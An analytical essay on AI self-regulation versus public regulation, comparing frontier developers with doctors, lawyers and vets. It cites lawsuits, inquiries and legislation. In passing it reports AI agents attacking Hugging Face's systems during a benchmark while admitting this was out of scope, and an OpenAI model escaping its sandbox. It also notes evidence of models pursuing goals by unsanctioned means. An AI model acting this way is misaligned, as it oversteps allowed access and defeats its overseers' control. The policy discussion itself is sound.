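A patient who agrees to an operation accepts its risks in return for its benefits, and can usually go to another surgeon. Someone who dies in an attack planned with an AI model's help may never have used the model or had a chance to refuse the risk. Deciding whether to accept a one in ten thousand chance of such an attack for better medicines, or for a company's lead over its rivals, depends on what people value. Those who might die have at least as good a claim to make that decision as those who would profit, and most of them can take part only through elections.

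Rollin's standard does not fully answer this objection. It requires professionals to work out what an informed public would want, but the actual public decides nothing unless the profession fails. Independent directors on an SRO's board would help less than they seem to, because voters cannot remove them. Public agency officials are also unelected, but legislators can question them, cut their budget or overrule them by statute.

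Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, an essay for a University of Toronto institute, accepts that lawyers and doctors regulate themselves effectively in many countries. Wong thinks AI is different because it is spreading into so many parts of life that regulating it means settling contested ethical questions. Governments have defined words such as "fair" and "responsible" poorly, which lets companies supply their own definitions. Those definitions can become law when a company's rule turns into normal practice and a legislature short of expertise copies it into a statute. A rule that first served the company's goals then binds everyone.

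However, the argument from democratic authority fits national governments poorly, because a model trained in California could harm people in Nigeria, who cannot vote in American elections. Kahn points out that US rules on commercial distribution would also not cover a model that another country built for its own military. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that in October 2026 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator. Such a body could cover more of the people at risk, but they would influence it only through their governments.

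### Whether a state can learn enough

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, agreed that relying too much on self-regulation fails to hold AI companies to democratic demands, although Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI. But they also thought legislatures and regulators lacked the technical knowledge to turn those demands into good legal requirements, so they proposed private regulators.

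Rollin's own history suggests that a state can overcome a lack of expertise. People who had managed laboratory animals helped draft the laws of 1985, so Congress did not have to choose between rules written in ignorance and no rules. Drug regulation is a larger example. Kahn notes that many countries rely heavily on the FDA's decisions about whether a drug is safe, so a public agency can become expert in products that few voters understand.

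A regulator may also need less knowledge than a developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. An official who couldn't train the model can still notice a missing test or a conclusion that the data don't support.

Britain started early, in 2023, when the government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce an initial £100 million. Later that year it turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute. According to Adam Beaumont of the institute, as summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, its staff test models before and after release and run red-team exercises, in which they try to make a model misbehave. They also publish Inspect, free software for running such tests, partly to encourage independent auditors. But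 the institute began without any legal power to demand access to a model, so it depended on developers' consent.

The institute's work is already cited in the American debate. Frazier's abstract in Legal Theory Blog uses the institute's tests as evidence that frontier models may pursue long-term goals by unsanctioned means. Frazier then writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting such risks or judging developers' safeguards. That claim fits awkwardly with his evidence, since a government institute ran the tests, though it is more persuasive as a description of the US government.

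The US testing centre, CAISI, began as the AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024, less than 1 percent of FINRA's budget. Like the British institute, it started by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. After the administration replaced Burns and Fall resigned, Arvind Raman, director of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became its acting head in July 2026. Kahn reports that some people believed the centre had lost influence as departments fought over who should lead on AI.

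These troubles come more from politics than from ignorance. Of the three experts who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations essay, one had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and another had been chief AI adviser at NIST. Both now work at think tanks. The federal government can evidently attract such people, but it may struggle to keep them.

The EU AI Office has a stronger legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, as Schuett and colleagues explain, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the Office. When the European Commission set up the Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, so considerably fewer would be able to analyse a frontier model.

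Compulsory disclosure has limits too, because a company can disclose only what it knows. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for such properties. A legislature could avoid this by requiring developers to test for them in every case and letting officials run their own tests. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on large developers for much of its information for the foreseeable future, whatever laws a legislature passes.

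The second claim is therefore partly right. A state that can judge a developer's evidence does not need to let the developer set the standard. Britain has shown that a government can hire people to do some of this work. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has a less stable testing centre and would have to rebuild it before it could regulate them well.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

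Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI companies, whichever models they build. They contrast this with SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million.

OpenAI's introduction of o1 that same month showed how quickly such a threshold could become outdated. The model gets better results by doing more computation after the user asks a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

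Training computation is also hard to define. Developers once used about 99 percent of it to teach a model to predict text, but by 2025 outside observers thought that the later stages of training took 10 to 20 percent. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computation that produces artificial training data, or a failed run that the company restarts. If a covered model designed a successor that needed less computation, they would also have to decide whether to cover the successor.

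Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute instead covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. Officials would find it much easier to track these companies than every new training method.

A covered company would be responsible for its whole operation, including guarding a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government stole it, or failing to vet an employee who then sabotaged its safety systems. It might also own one model that can act skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has some. The two could look acceptable separately but be dangerous together. The same approach could also cover the OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox during internal testing.

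They draw a comparison with banks. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product, but a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight if its procedures fail. A widely used AI model is more like the bank's product, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer has to keep responding.

However, spending is only a rough guide to danger. A company that copied its rivals' methods might build a model as dangerous as last year's best for well under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such gaps because they want scarce officials to concentrate on the frontier. They also take no position on how strict the rules should be or who should write them. Their design works for direct public regulation, but it isn't an argument for it, because Thomas's SRO could use the same threshold.

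### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues compare two ways a legislature could regulate developers. It could require them to follow a broad principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous abilities by a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, and companies know exactly what to do, but the rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce because somebody has to judge each case.

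They recommend starting mainly with principles, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build up their own capacity. The principles would become specific rules as knowledge improved. Suppose a law at first required only that developers keep the risk of biological misuse low. One company might test its model by giving it to novices in a laboratory, and another by asking it exam questions. If the laboratory trials predicted misuse better, the regulator could make them compulsory.

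The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and an advocate of self-regulation could accept several of them. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, developers are best placed to improve those practices, and regulators have limited expertise and access. They still want binding law because they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. On this view, ignorance is a good reason for the state to write general rules at first, but not for it to leave the rules to the companies.

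The early years would be the hardest, because applying a principle takes more judgement than applying a rule, and the regulator would still have little expertise. A developer's lawyers could argue that almost any set of tests makes a model "safe and secure".

Wong's warning about company rules becoming law also applies here. If a regulator turned the developers' existing practices into rules, it could adopt their choice of acceptable risk along with their testing methods. It would do better to learn the methods from the engineers and decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

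### What an industry body could still do

Some critics of self-regulation would still allow industry bodies a role. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive US think tank, published two essays on the subject in September 2026. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) agreed that the dangers of AI are real but argued that they call for public power and democratic oversight, with workers and civil society taking part. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argued that a self-regulatory organisation could be one piece of AI regulation but never all of it. The Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes him as allowing self-regulation only "a small part" in a wider system of public rules.

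Under such a division, an SRO might maintain shared testing software or train auditors, while a public agency set risk limits and punished violations. Steele worries most that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. An SRO confined to technical work would have less power to favour those companies.

American financial regulation has moved some way in this direction. In the 1930s the government left most of the work to the industry's self-regulatory organisations (SROs) but kept the power to step in, which the SEC's chairman William O. Douglas likened to a loaded "shotgun" behind the door. According to the Cato Institute, experience showed that the SROs weren't doing everything regulation needed. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules and to enforce the law directly. But Congress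 kept the SROs, so Thomas could cite the same history in favour of his plan.

Bengio demands a roadmap for when testing should move from voluntary to mandatory. Hassabis would wait until the tests had proved effective, which the industry could dispute for years. A timetable could instead set a date after which no developer may release a frontier model without passing the tests, and let only a public agency postpone that date. Careful companies would then know how long they had to put up with less careful competitors. Amodei's proposed agency, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likens to the Federal Aviation Administration, would skip the voluntary stage.

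A fixed date could also force companies to use bad tests because good ones were not ready. According to Digital Watch, Bengio favours assessing risk separately for each capability, because general-purpose models are good at some tasks and poor at others. Setting a separate date for each capability's test could partly solve the problem, since a sound test for cyberattacks could become compulsory before one that detects deception was ready.

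### Slow laws, outdated tests and the advantage of size

The usual reply is that the state is too slow. The legal scholar Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, writes that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". City Journal concludes that fast-moving industries should regulate themselves. SB 1047 supports Gavoor's complaint, since its threshold was out of date before the law could take effect and would have missed o1-mini. A bad test in a statute also does more harm than one in a company's own policy, because every developer has to run it until Congress replaces it.

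Wong answers that some of the delay comes from hearing many points of view and keeping lawmakers accountable. This justifies taking time to decide how much risk to accept, but not taking two years to replace a test. Legislators could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the tests to an agency, which is roughly what Schuett and colleagues propose.

US agencies have lost some of their power to do that job. *Governing AI Without Agencies* points out that courts generally no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and that companies have gained new ways to challenge rules and penalties. It predicts that industry self-regulation will become a primary way of governing AI in the United States in the near term. The forecast may well be right, but it does not show that the result would be good. An essay in The Dispatch warns that giving up on public institutions in favour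 of private ones can be self-fulfilling. If Congress leaves AI to the industry because no agency is competent to regulate it, Congress has little reason to build a competent agency.

A public regulator can also act arbitrarily. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that a statute would achieve little unless it also limited the export-control powers that the administration used against Anthropic's models in June. Otherwise the president's officials could bypass the new rules whenever they found them inconvenient.

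Large companies might welcome costly regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain, in a report that Global News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would add 2 percent to the expenses of a company that spends $1 billion on research and 20 percent to those of one that spends $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would exempt the smaller company. A company that had just crossed the threshold would have to comply, but one with $1 billion for research can probably afford another $20 million.

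Other kinds of public regulation would spread the burden much more widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that was under active consideration until March 2025 and would have regulated the uses of AI. They thought it might have required an employer who advertised a job on social media to have a risk management plan, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Developers can also gain from weak laws. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns against a federal law that requires basic disclosures and stops states from demanding more. Such a law would cost a start-up very little, so the complaint about expensive compliance would not apply, but the largest developers could carry on much as before with the government's apparent approval.

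## Whether AI developers resemble a profession

People who want AI developers to regulate themselves often point to doctors and lawyers, who already do. The comparison helps their case only if developers are enough like a profession. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, points out that besides licences, discipline and codes of ethics, professionals who give advice have fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully in the client's interest. A client who gets bad advice can sue for malpractice. The table compares doctors, lawyers and vets with frontier AI developers.

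| | Medicine | Law | Veterinary practice | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Each doctor | Each lawyer | Each vet | Nobody |
| Whom they must serve | The patient | The client, within duties to the court | The animal, the owner and the public | Shareholders; duties to users and third parties are in dispute |
| Shared aim | The patient's health | Loyal service to clients within the law | Animal health and welfare, subject to owners' wishes | None beyond broad promises of safety |
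| Settled methods | Many, with long records of results | Statutes, precedents and procedure | Many, often close to medicine's | Few, and new models outdate them |
| Control of entry | Accredited training, exams and a licensing body | Accredited training, exams and a licensing body | Accredited training, exams and a licensing body | Money, computing power and skilled staff |
| Discipline and expulsion | A board can suspend or strike off | A court or bar can disbar | A regulator can strike off | No professional body can bar a company from the work |
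| Redress for those harmed | Malpractice claims and complaints | Malpractice claims and complaints | The owner can sue or complain, but the animal cannot | Product liability and negligence claims, many still undecided |
| Who pays | Patients, insurers or the state | Clients, sometimes the state | Owners, sometimes through insurance | Customers and investors |

Some of the gaps in the last column exist only because nobody has legislated. A single statute could require licences, set up a disciplinary board and give injured people a clear right to compensation. But no statute can give competing companies a shared aim or supply methods that nobody has invented yet, so those two rows matter most to whether developers could become a profession.

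The price of computing power already makes frontier AI hard to enter, but it excludes people for lacking money rather than for the incompetence or dishonesty that a medical board tries to screen out.

The professions also license individuals, while most plans for AI would license or supervise companies. A doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising, but a company can dismiss the employee it blames for a disaster and keep the incentives that led to it.

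Models further complicate the comparison because they now give some of the advice themselves. The McGill article points out that the threat of discipline may keep a human adviser to the professional standard but is unlikely to work on a machine-learning system. Disciplining the programmers is also less effective the more the system's behaviour comes from its training. The article suggests that an AI system should itself need a licence before it gives professional advice without human supervision. Developers can, however, retrain a model, an option a medical board does not have with a doctor.

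### Mittelstadt's four differences

The best-known argument against the comparison with medicine came from Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had settled on ones close to those of medical ethics, such as respecting people's autonomy and preventing harm. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that AI development lacked what makes medicine's principles effective: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

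**Aims and duties.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Hospitals have budgets to meet, but regulation limits how far they can put money before patients. Mittelstadt saw no equivalent in private AI companies, which owe their main duties to shareholders and have no "patient" whose interests come first.

No general fiduciary duty to users has replaced that arrangement, but some philosophers now think one already exists. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour once a deployment invites enough reliance. Developers control how an assistant behaves, users cannot check whose interests it serves, and its attentive manner encourages them to depend on it. In Lange's view, a developer that designs a product this way has undertaken to act for the user, even if it disclaims this in the contract.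 A general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone used it for months and trusted it with personal information. A developer might then breach its duty of loyalty by training the assistant to keep people talking, even if this harmed no one.

Courts would have to accept this argument before users could rely on it. It also covers only users, and Lange takes no position on what developers owe everyone else.

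**History and norms.** Many of medicine's ethical rules came after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research. Mittelstadt thought nothing comparable had happened in AI development.

AI development has since had events that could have prompted a shared standard. In July 2026 OpenAI gave AI agents a coding benchmark to solve, and they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. According to Axios, one agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen its security. That was a serious response, but it was one company responding to its own failure, whereas the Nuremberg Code set a standard for anyone who experimented on people.

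Mittelstadt also doubted that people who built AI for uses as different as insurance and criminal sentencing could share a professional culture. This is less of a problem for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and they build similar products by similar methods.

Doctors usually decide what to do by following hospital policies, precedents and ethics committee rulings that have been tested and revised over many years, rather than by consulting the principle of beneficence. In 2019 AI developers had little comparable guidance for turning a commitment to "fairness" into code. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes interviews at three Finnish health start-ups, where one answer about accountability was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule".

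Frontier developers have made real progress here with their safety frameworks. But Mittelstadt warned that agreement on a principle does not justify the specific requirements people derive from it. Developers may all agree that a model should not help anyone build a biological weapon but still disagree about which test result is bad enough to delay a release. They have no institutions like those in medicine that settle such disagreements for the whole profession.

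**Accountability.** Mittelstadt noted that the ACM and the IEEE could expel a member but could not stop that person from working, which is still true. FutureScot reports that the British Computer Society wants licences for high-stakes AI roles. Like the other proposals to license individuals, this would need a law.

Codes without penalties seem to do very little. In an experiment cited by Corrêa and colleagues, McNamara and others gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and found no evidence that the ACM's code of ethics influenced the participants' decisions. Mittelstadt cites a review of many such studies, which found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

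Legal accountability has grown much faster. Europe and some US states have new laws, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI alone faced more than 50 such suits by September 2026. In one that the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarised, the plaintiffs called ChatGPT a defective product and accused OpenAI of negligence. These are not malpractice cases, so the courts are therefore treating OpenAI more like a manufacturer than like a doctor. They have yet to decide how far existing law makes it liable.

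Mittelstadt left open the possibility that AI developers could become a profession, and he suggested licensing those who build high-risk systems. But he also wanted AI ethics to cover companies and their business models, because employers constrain what individual developers can do.

### A patient who does not pay

Unlike most doctors, a vet is supposed to protect a patient who neither hires her nor can complain about her. She treats the animal but bills the owner, and Rollin therefore asks which of the two she should put first.

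In Britain, new members of the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons promise "above all" to ensure the health and welfare of the animals in their care. *The autonomy principle in companion veterinary medicine* (Hiestand, 2022) shows that this duty is much weaker in practice. Under the College's guidance, a vet's own preference cannot override an owner's specific wishes except on "exceptional welfare grounds". If a vet thinks a dog in pain should be put down and the owner is not ready, the vet will usually offer palliative care, and the dog may go on suffering for weeks. The vet has few powers to insist, because the law treats the dog as property.

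Rollin later estimated that more than 90 percent of vets lean towards the paediatrician's model, in which the patient comes first. Nearly all vets may therefore have the right values and still do what the client wants. Paediatricians have more power to act on their values, because they can challenge a parent's decision that harms the child. Vets in industrial farming may have the least power. *Speaking Up* (Hernandez, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) notes that they can find it particularly hard to separate their duty to the animals from their duty to the corporation that employs them. An engineer who thinks her company's model is dangerous has much the same problem.

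The public is in some ways in the animal's position. The customer pays and gives the instructions, but what the customer wants may endanger someone who has perhaps never used the model, such as the victim of an attack planned with its help.

Unlike a dog at the vet, the people an AI model might harm can complain, vote and sue. But they can complain only about dangers they have heard of, and those who die in an attack cannot complain afterwards. They are also worse off than the dog in one respect, because a vet can see that the dog is in pain, while a developer usually has no idea which people its model might harm.

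Developers can also refuse a request or close an account without the customer's consent, a power that vets lack. It is harder to decide whether they must do anything more for people other than the customer. Psychotherapists in California have had such a duty since 1976, when the state's highest court decided *Tarasoff*. A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later did so. The court held that a therapist in that situation must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Most US states now recognise some version of this duty, according to an essay published in both the Cobb County Courier and Fortune (2026).

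Families of the victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are asking whether OpenAI had a similar duty. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who had repeatedly described gun violence to ChatGPT. Staff discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it. The user opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed two relatives at home and six people at the school, then herself (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province alleges in its own suit that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

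OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. In a motion that became public on 7 December 2026, it denied having a therapist's special duty to warn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

The company's distinction from therapy is reasonable, because a therapist knows her patient, while a developer has to pick out a few dangerous people among millions. Suppose ten users in a million are planning an attack, and a company's reviewers identify nine of them but also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the rest. The police would receive about 1,009 reports, of which nine would be correct. The essay in Fortune raises false alarms as a concern for this reason, but it also notes that AI companies have much weaker duties of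 confidentiality than therapists, so requiring them to report is easier to justify. False alarms are also less of a problem once staff have read the conversations and some of them think the police should know.

Lange's proposal could worsen this conflict. If developers owed users a therapist's loyalty without also owing outsiders a therapist's duty to warn, dangerous users would gain protection but their potential victims would not.

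A company can deny a legal duty in court and still accept a moral one. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Sam Altman apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Rollin's standard is closer to the apology than to the motion, because it depends on what an informed public would have wanted OpenAI to do. The public is unlikely to grant a developer a profession's freedom if the developer refuses the duties to outsiders that come with it.

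### Developers who do not understand their models

Rollin's bargain also requires the group to know more than the public, and AI developers clearly do. They have the training data, the results of failed experiments and staff who have trained many models. Yet they say they do not understand what they have made. This often alarms outsiders, and Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that they are right to be alarmed, because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

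It comes from the way developers make the models. A programmer writes the steps that ordinary software follows, whereas the developer of a language model chooses its general design, data and training method. Training then produces billions of numbers whose workings nobody planned. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. They have found "features", patterns inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts such as hesitation, and have traced some of the steps that connect them. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which leads to Austin.

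Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. In a separate experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas someone examining a new model doesn't know whether it has one.

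Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on stress-testing models, wrote that checking whether a model has the aims its developers intended was "starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up. The attack on Hugging Face produced so much evidence that the outside investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

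A profession can manage without fully understanding its tools if it can reliably predict their results. Doctors still lack a complete explanation of how general anaesthetics work, but they have given these drugs to so many people that they can estimate the risks fairly well, and human bodies do not change much from one decade to the next. Frontier AI developers often cannot fully explain how their models work or reliably predict what they will do. They replace their models within months, and the old model's safety record is only weak evidence about the new one.

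Arrow observed that patients rely on doctors to judge what a treatment will do. AI developers know a great deal about how they made a model but much less about what it will do. They find out mostly by giving it tasks and watching what it does, which a government institute with enough access and computing power can also do. The companies' engineers will still know more about how to fix problems, but part of their advantage in finding them comes from access, which a law could require the companies to share.

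Rollin's standard also becomes harder to apply, because it refers to a public that understands the work, and nobody fully understands frontier AI. The closest equivalent would be a public that knew how little the experts knew. It would probably want wider safety margins and more evidence before each release, but it might not know what else to demand. Amodei considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful models work, but he opposed, for now, requiring companies to scan their models' inner workings, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices instead.

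### How medicine acquired its methods

Developers can fairly answer that no profession began with settled methods. The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847, before doctors had accepted that germs cause disease. According to Mittelstadt, that code covered only professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients, and respect for their autonomy came much later. Veterinary ethics is younger still. Vets had been treating animals under licence for generations by 2011, yet a survey that year, cited by Hernandez and colleagues, found that only 13 of 21 veterinary colleges in North America and the Caribbean treated ethics as a core part of the curriculum and only seven formally assessed students on it.

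On this view, a profession is partly a way of acquiring knowledge, so it makes little sense to demand that knowledge before the profession can form. Schools teach what the last generation learned, and disciplinary cases show what counts as negligence. In an interview with Fordham University, Sharma said that a hospital that discovers a life-saving surgical technique cannot keep it as a competitive advantage, whereas AI companies treat their findings as confidential business information. A professional body could require them to share what they learn about safety.

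This is a good argument for building such institutions early, but a weaker one for giving developers autonomy while they learn. A bad doctor in 1847 could harm only his own patients, and the profession had more than a century to improve. A frontier developer may have only months between models, and a single mistake could harm people worldwide.

People outside medicine also helped set its standards. Judges wrote the Nuremberg Code, and a commission created by Congress wrote the Belmont Report after the public learned about the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It took a newspaper story to end the study, even though the doctors had published their results in medical journals throughout and American medicine by then had licences, boards and a code of ethics more than a century old.

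## How medicine, law, veterinary practice and auditing kept or lost their autonomy

Rollin warned that the public would notice when a profession failed and would then regulate it badly. Since the 1990s, legislators have reduced the autonomy of British doctors, English and Welsh lawyers and American auditors, and they will probably do the same to British vets. People who cite doctors and lawyers as proof that self-regulation works are often thinking of an arrangement that ended years ago, at least in Britain.

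### British medicine after Bristol and Shipman

The General Medical Council (GMC) has registered British doctors since 1858 and can strike them off. Until 2003 its council had 104 members. Most were doctors, and the largest group was elected by other doctors. The GMC dealt with individual misconduct, but nobody had a clear duty to check whether a particular hospital's patients were dying more often than they should.

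A public inquiry led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy estimated in 2001 that, between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary than would have died at a typical English unit. It also judged that about a third of the children who had open-heart surgery there received less than adequate care.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988, was worried by how long children's heart operations took and how many babies died. He wrote to the chief executive in 1990 and later collected figures of his own. The satirical magazine Private Eye ran items about the unit in 1992. The operations continued until 1995, when a toddler, Joshua Loveday, died after surgery that Bolsin had tried to stop. In 1998, after Bolsin had moved to Australia, the General Medical Council struck off the senior surgeon and the chief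 executive, who was also a doctor, and barred a second surgeon from operating on children for three years.

The Kennedy inquiry found that Bristol had plenty of data, and that people could have questioned its death rates as early as the late 1980s. But the hospital, the health department and the surgeons' professional body had never settled which of them was responsible for monitoring quality.

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered his patients. An inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith identified 215 victims in 2002 and later put the total at about 250, killed between 1971 and 1998. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions for pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted, but the GMC only sent him a warning letter. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police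 investigated poorly and found nothing. He killed three more people before Angela Woodruff, a solicitor, realised that he had forged her mother's will. The statistician David Spiegelhalter later calculated that routine monitoring of death rates could have singled out Shipman by the mid-1980s.

A disciplinary body can't fairly be expected to guess that a doctor with a drug conviction is a murderer. But Smith also examined how the GMC handled doctors in general, and in 2004 she concluded that it was too inclined to protect them. She thought the elected members were part of the problem, because they depended on doctors' votes.

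The reforms took about a decade. An oversight body, now called the Professional Standards Authority, started work in 2003 and can take the GMC's disciplinary decisions to court if they are too lenient to protect the public. In 2008 the GMC's panels stopped requiring facts to be proved beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, and began asking only whether they were more likely than not. Elections to the council ended in 2009, and half the seats (now six of 12) went to people who were not doctors. Since 2012 doctors have had to show every five years that they are still fit to practise, an idea the GMC had discussed since the late 1990s.

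In 2005, some people in Britain were suggesting a lay majority on the General Medical Council. Cruess and Cruess, two doctors writing that year, thought this would end the profession's self-regulation and doubted it would happen. Parliament stopped one seat short of a lay majority, so by their definition British medicine still narrowly counts as self-regulating.

### Lawyers in England and Wales

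The Law Society used to both regulate solicitors and campaign on their behalf, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. The Law Society's main failure was that it could not keep up with complaints, and by the late 1990s its complaints office had a backlog of about 17,000. Clients experienced the delays themselves, so no whistleblower was needed to reveal the problem. In 1999 Parliament allowed ministers to appoint a commissioner to supervise the handling of complaints, and the commissioner fined the Law Society in 2006. Meanwhile, the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, had complained that lawyers' rules restricted competition.

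In 2003 the government asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the whole system. In December 2004 he recommended that the professional bodies keep day-to-day regulation under a new oversight board, provided that they separated it from their lobbying. He had considered moving all regulation to a new public authority, but he thought practitioners would be more committed to standards they had helped to write. Lawyers also have a special claim to independence from the government, because their clients often need to sue it.

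The Legal Services Act 2007 largely followed his plan. The Legal Services Board, which has a lay majority, approves changes to the regulators' rules and can direct or fine a regulator that performs badly. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and the Bar Standards Board took over regulation from the old professional bodies, and a new ombudsman took over client complaints. The Board began full operation in January 2010, more than ten years after the backlog had become a public embarrassment.

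This is supervised self-regulation, and its recent record is mixed. In 2023 the SRA closed the law firm Axiom Ince, where more than £60 million of clients' money had gone missing. A review commissioned by the Legal Services Board concluded the following year that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. A second review, in 2025, similarly criticised the SRA's handling of SSB Group, a Sheffield firm that had brought no-win, no-fee claims over faulty wall insulation. Many of SSB's clients faced large legal bills when it collapsed.

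In both cases the supervisor investigated only after the harm had occurred, but it gave the public an independent account of what the regulator had done wrong, which clients of the old Law Society had rarely had. Honest solicitors also paid for Axiom Ince when the SRA tripled each solicitor's annual contribution to the compensation fund, from £30 to £90. Such costs give the other members a good reason to want strict discipline.

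### Vets and the companies that bought their practices

British vets gained their privileges in stages. *Regulation of the veterinary profession* (Vaarten, De Briyne and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 1881 Act stopped unqualified people from calling themselves veterinary surgeons, but that Parliament didn't reserve the work itself for qualified vets until 1948. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS) still regulates vets under the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966.

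The 1966 Act applies to individuals. This made sense when only vets could own a practice, because a regulator with power over vets also had power over the owners. Since 1999 anyone has been able to own one. Defra's *Our vision for a thriving veterinary sector* (2026), a policy paper from the environment department, reports that 10 percent of practices were corporately owned in 2013 and about 60 percent are today. Six large groups own many of them. The RCVS can discipline a vet who recommends an unnecessary scan, but it cannot discipline a company that presses her to recommend one.

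Lawyers avoided this gap because the 2007 Act, which let outsiders own law firms, required each such firm to hold a licence and make a named lawyer responsible for compliance. Outsiders could also own British veterinary practices, but those practices did not need a licence.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for information about the pet market in September 2023 and received 56,000 responses in six weeks. The CMA reports that 45,000 came from the public and the rest from people working in the industry, a number equivalent to about a fifth of the country's vets and veterinary nurses. It opened a full investigation in May 2024 and published its conclusions on 24 March 2026.

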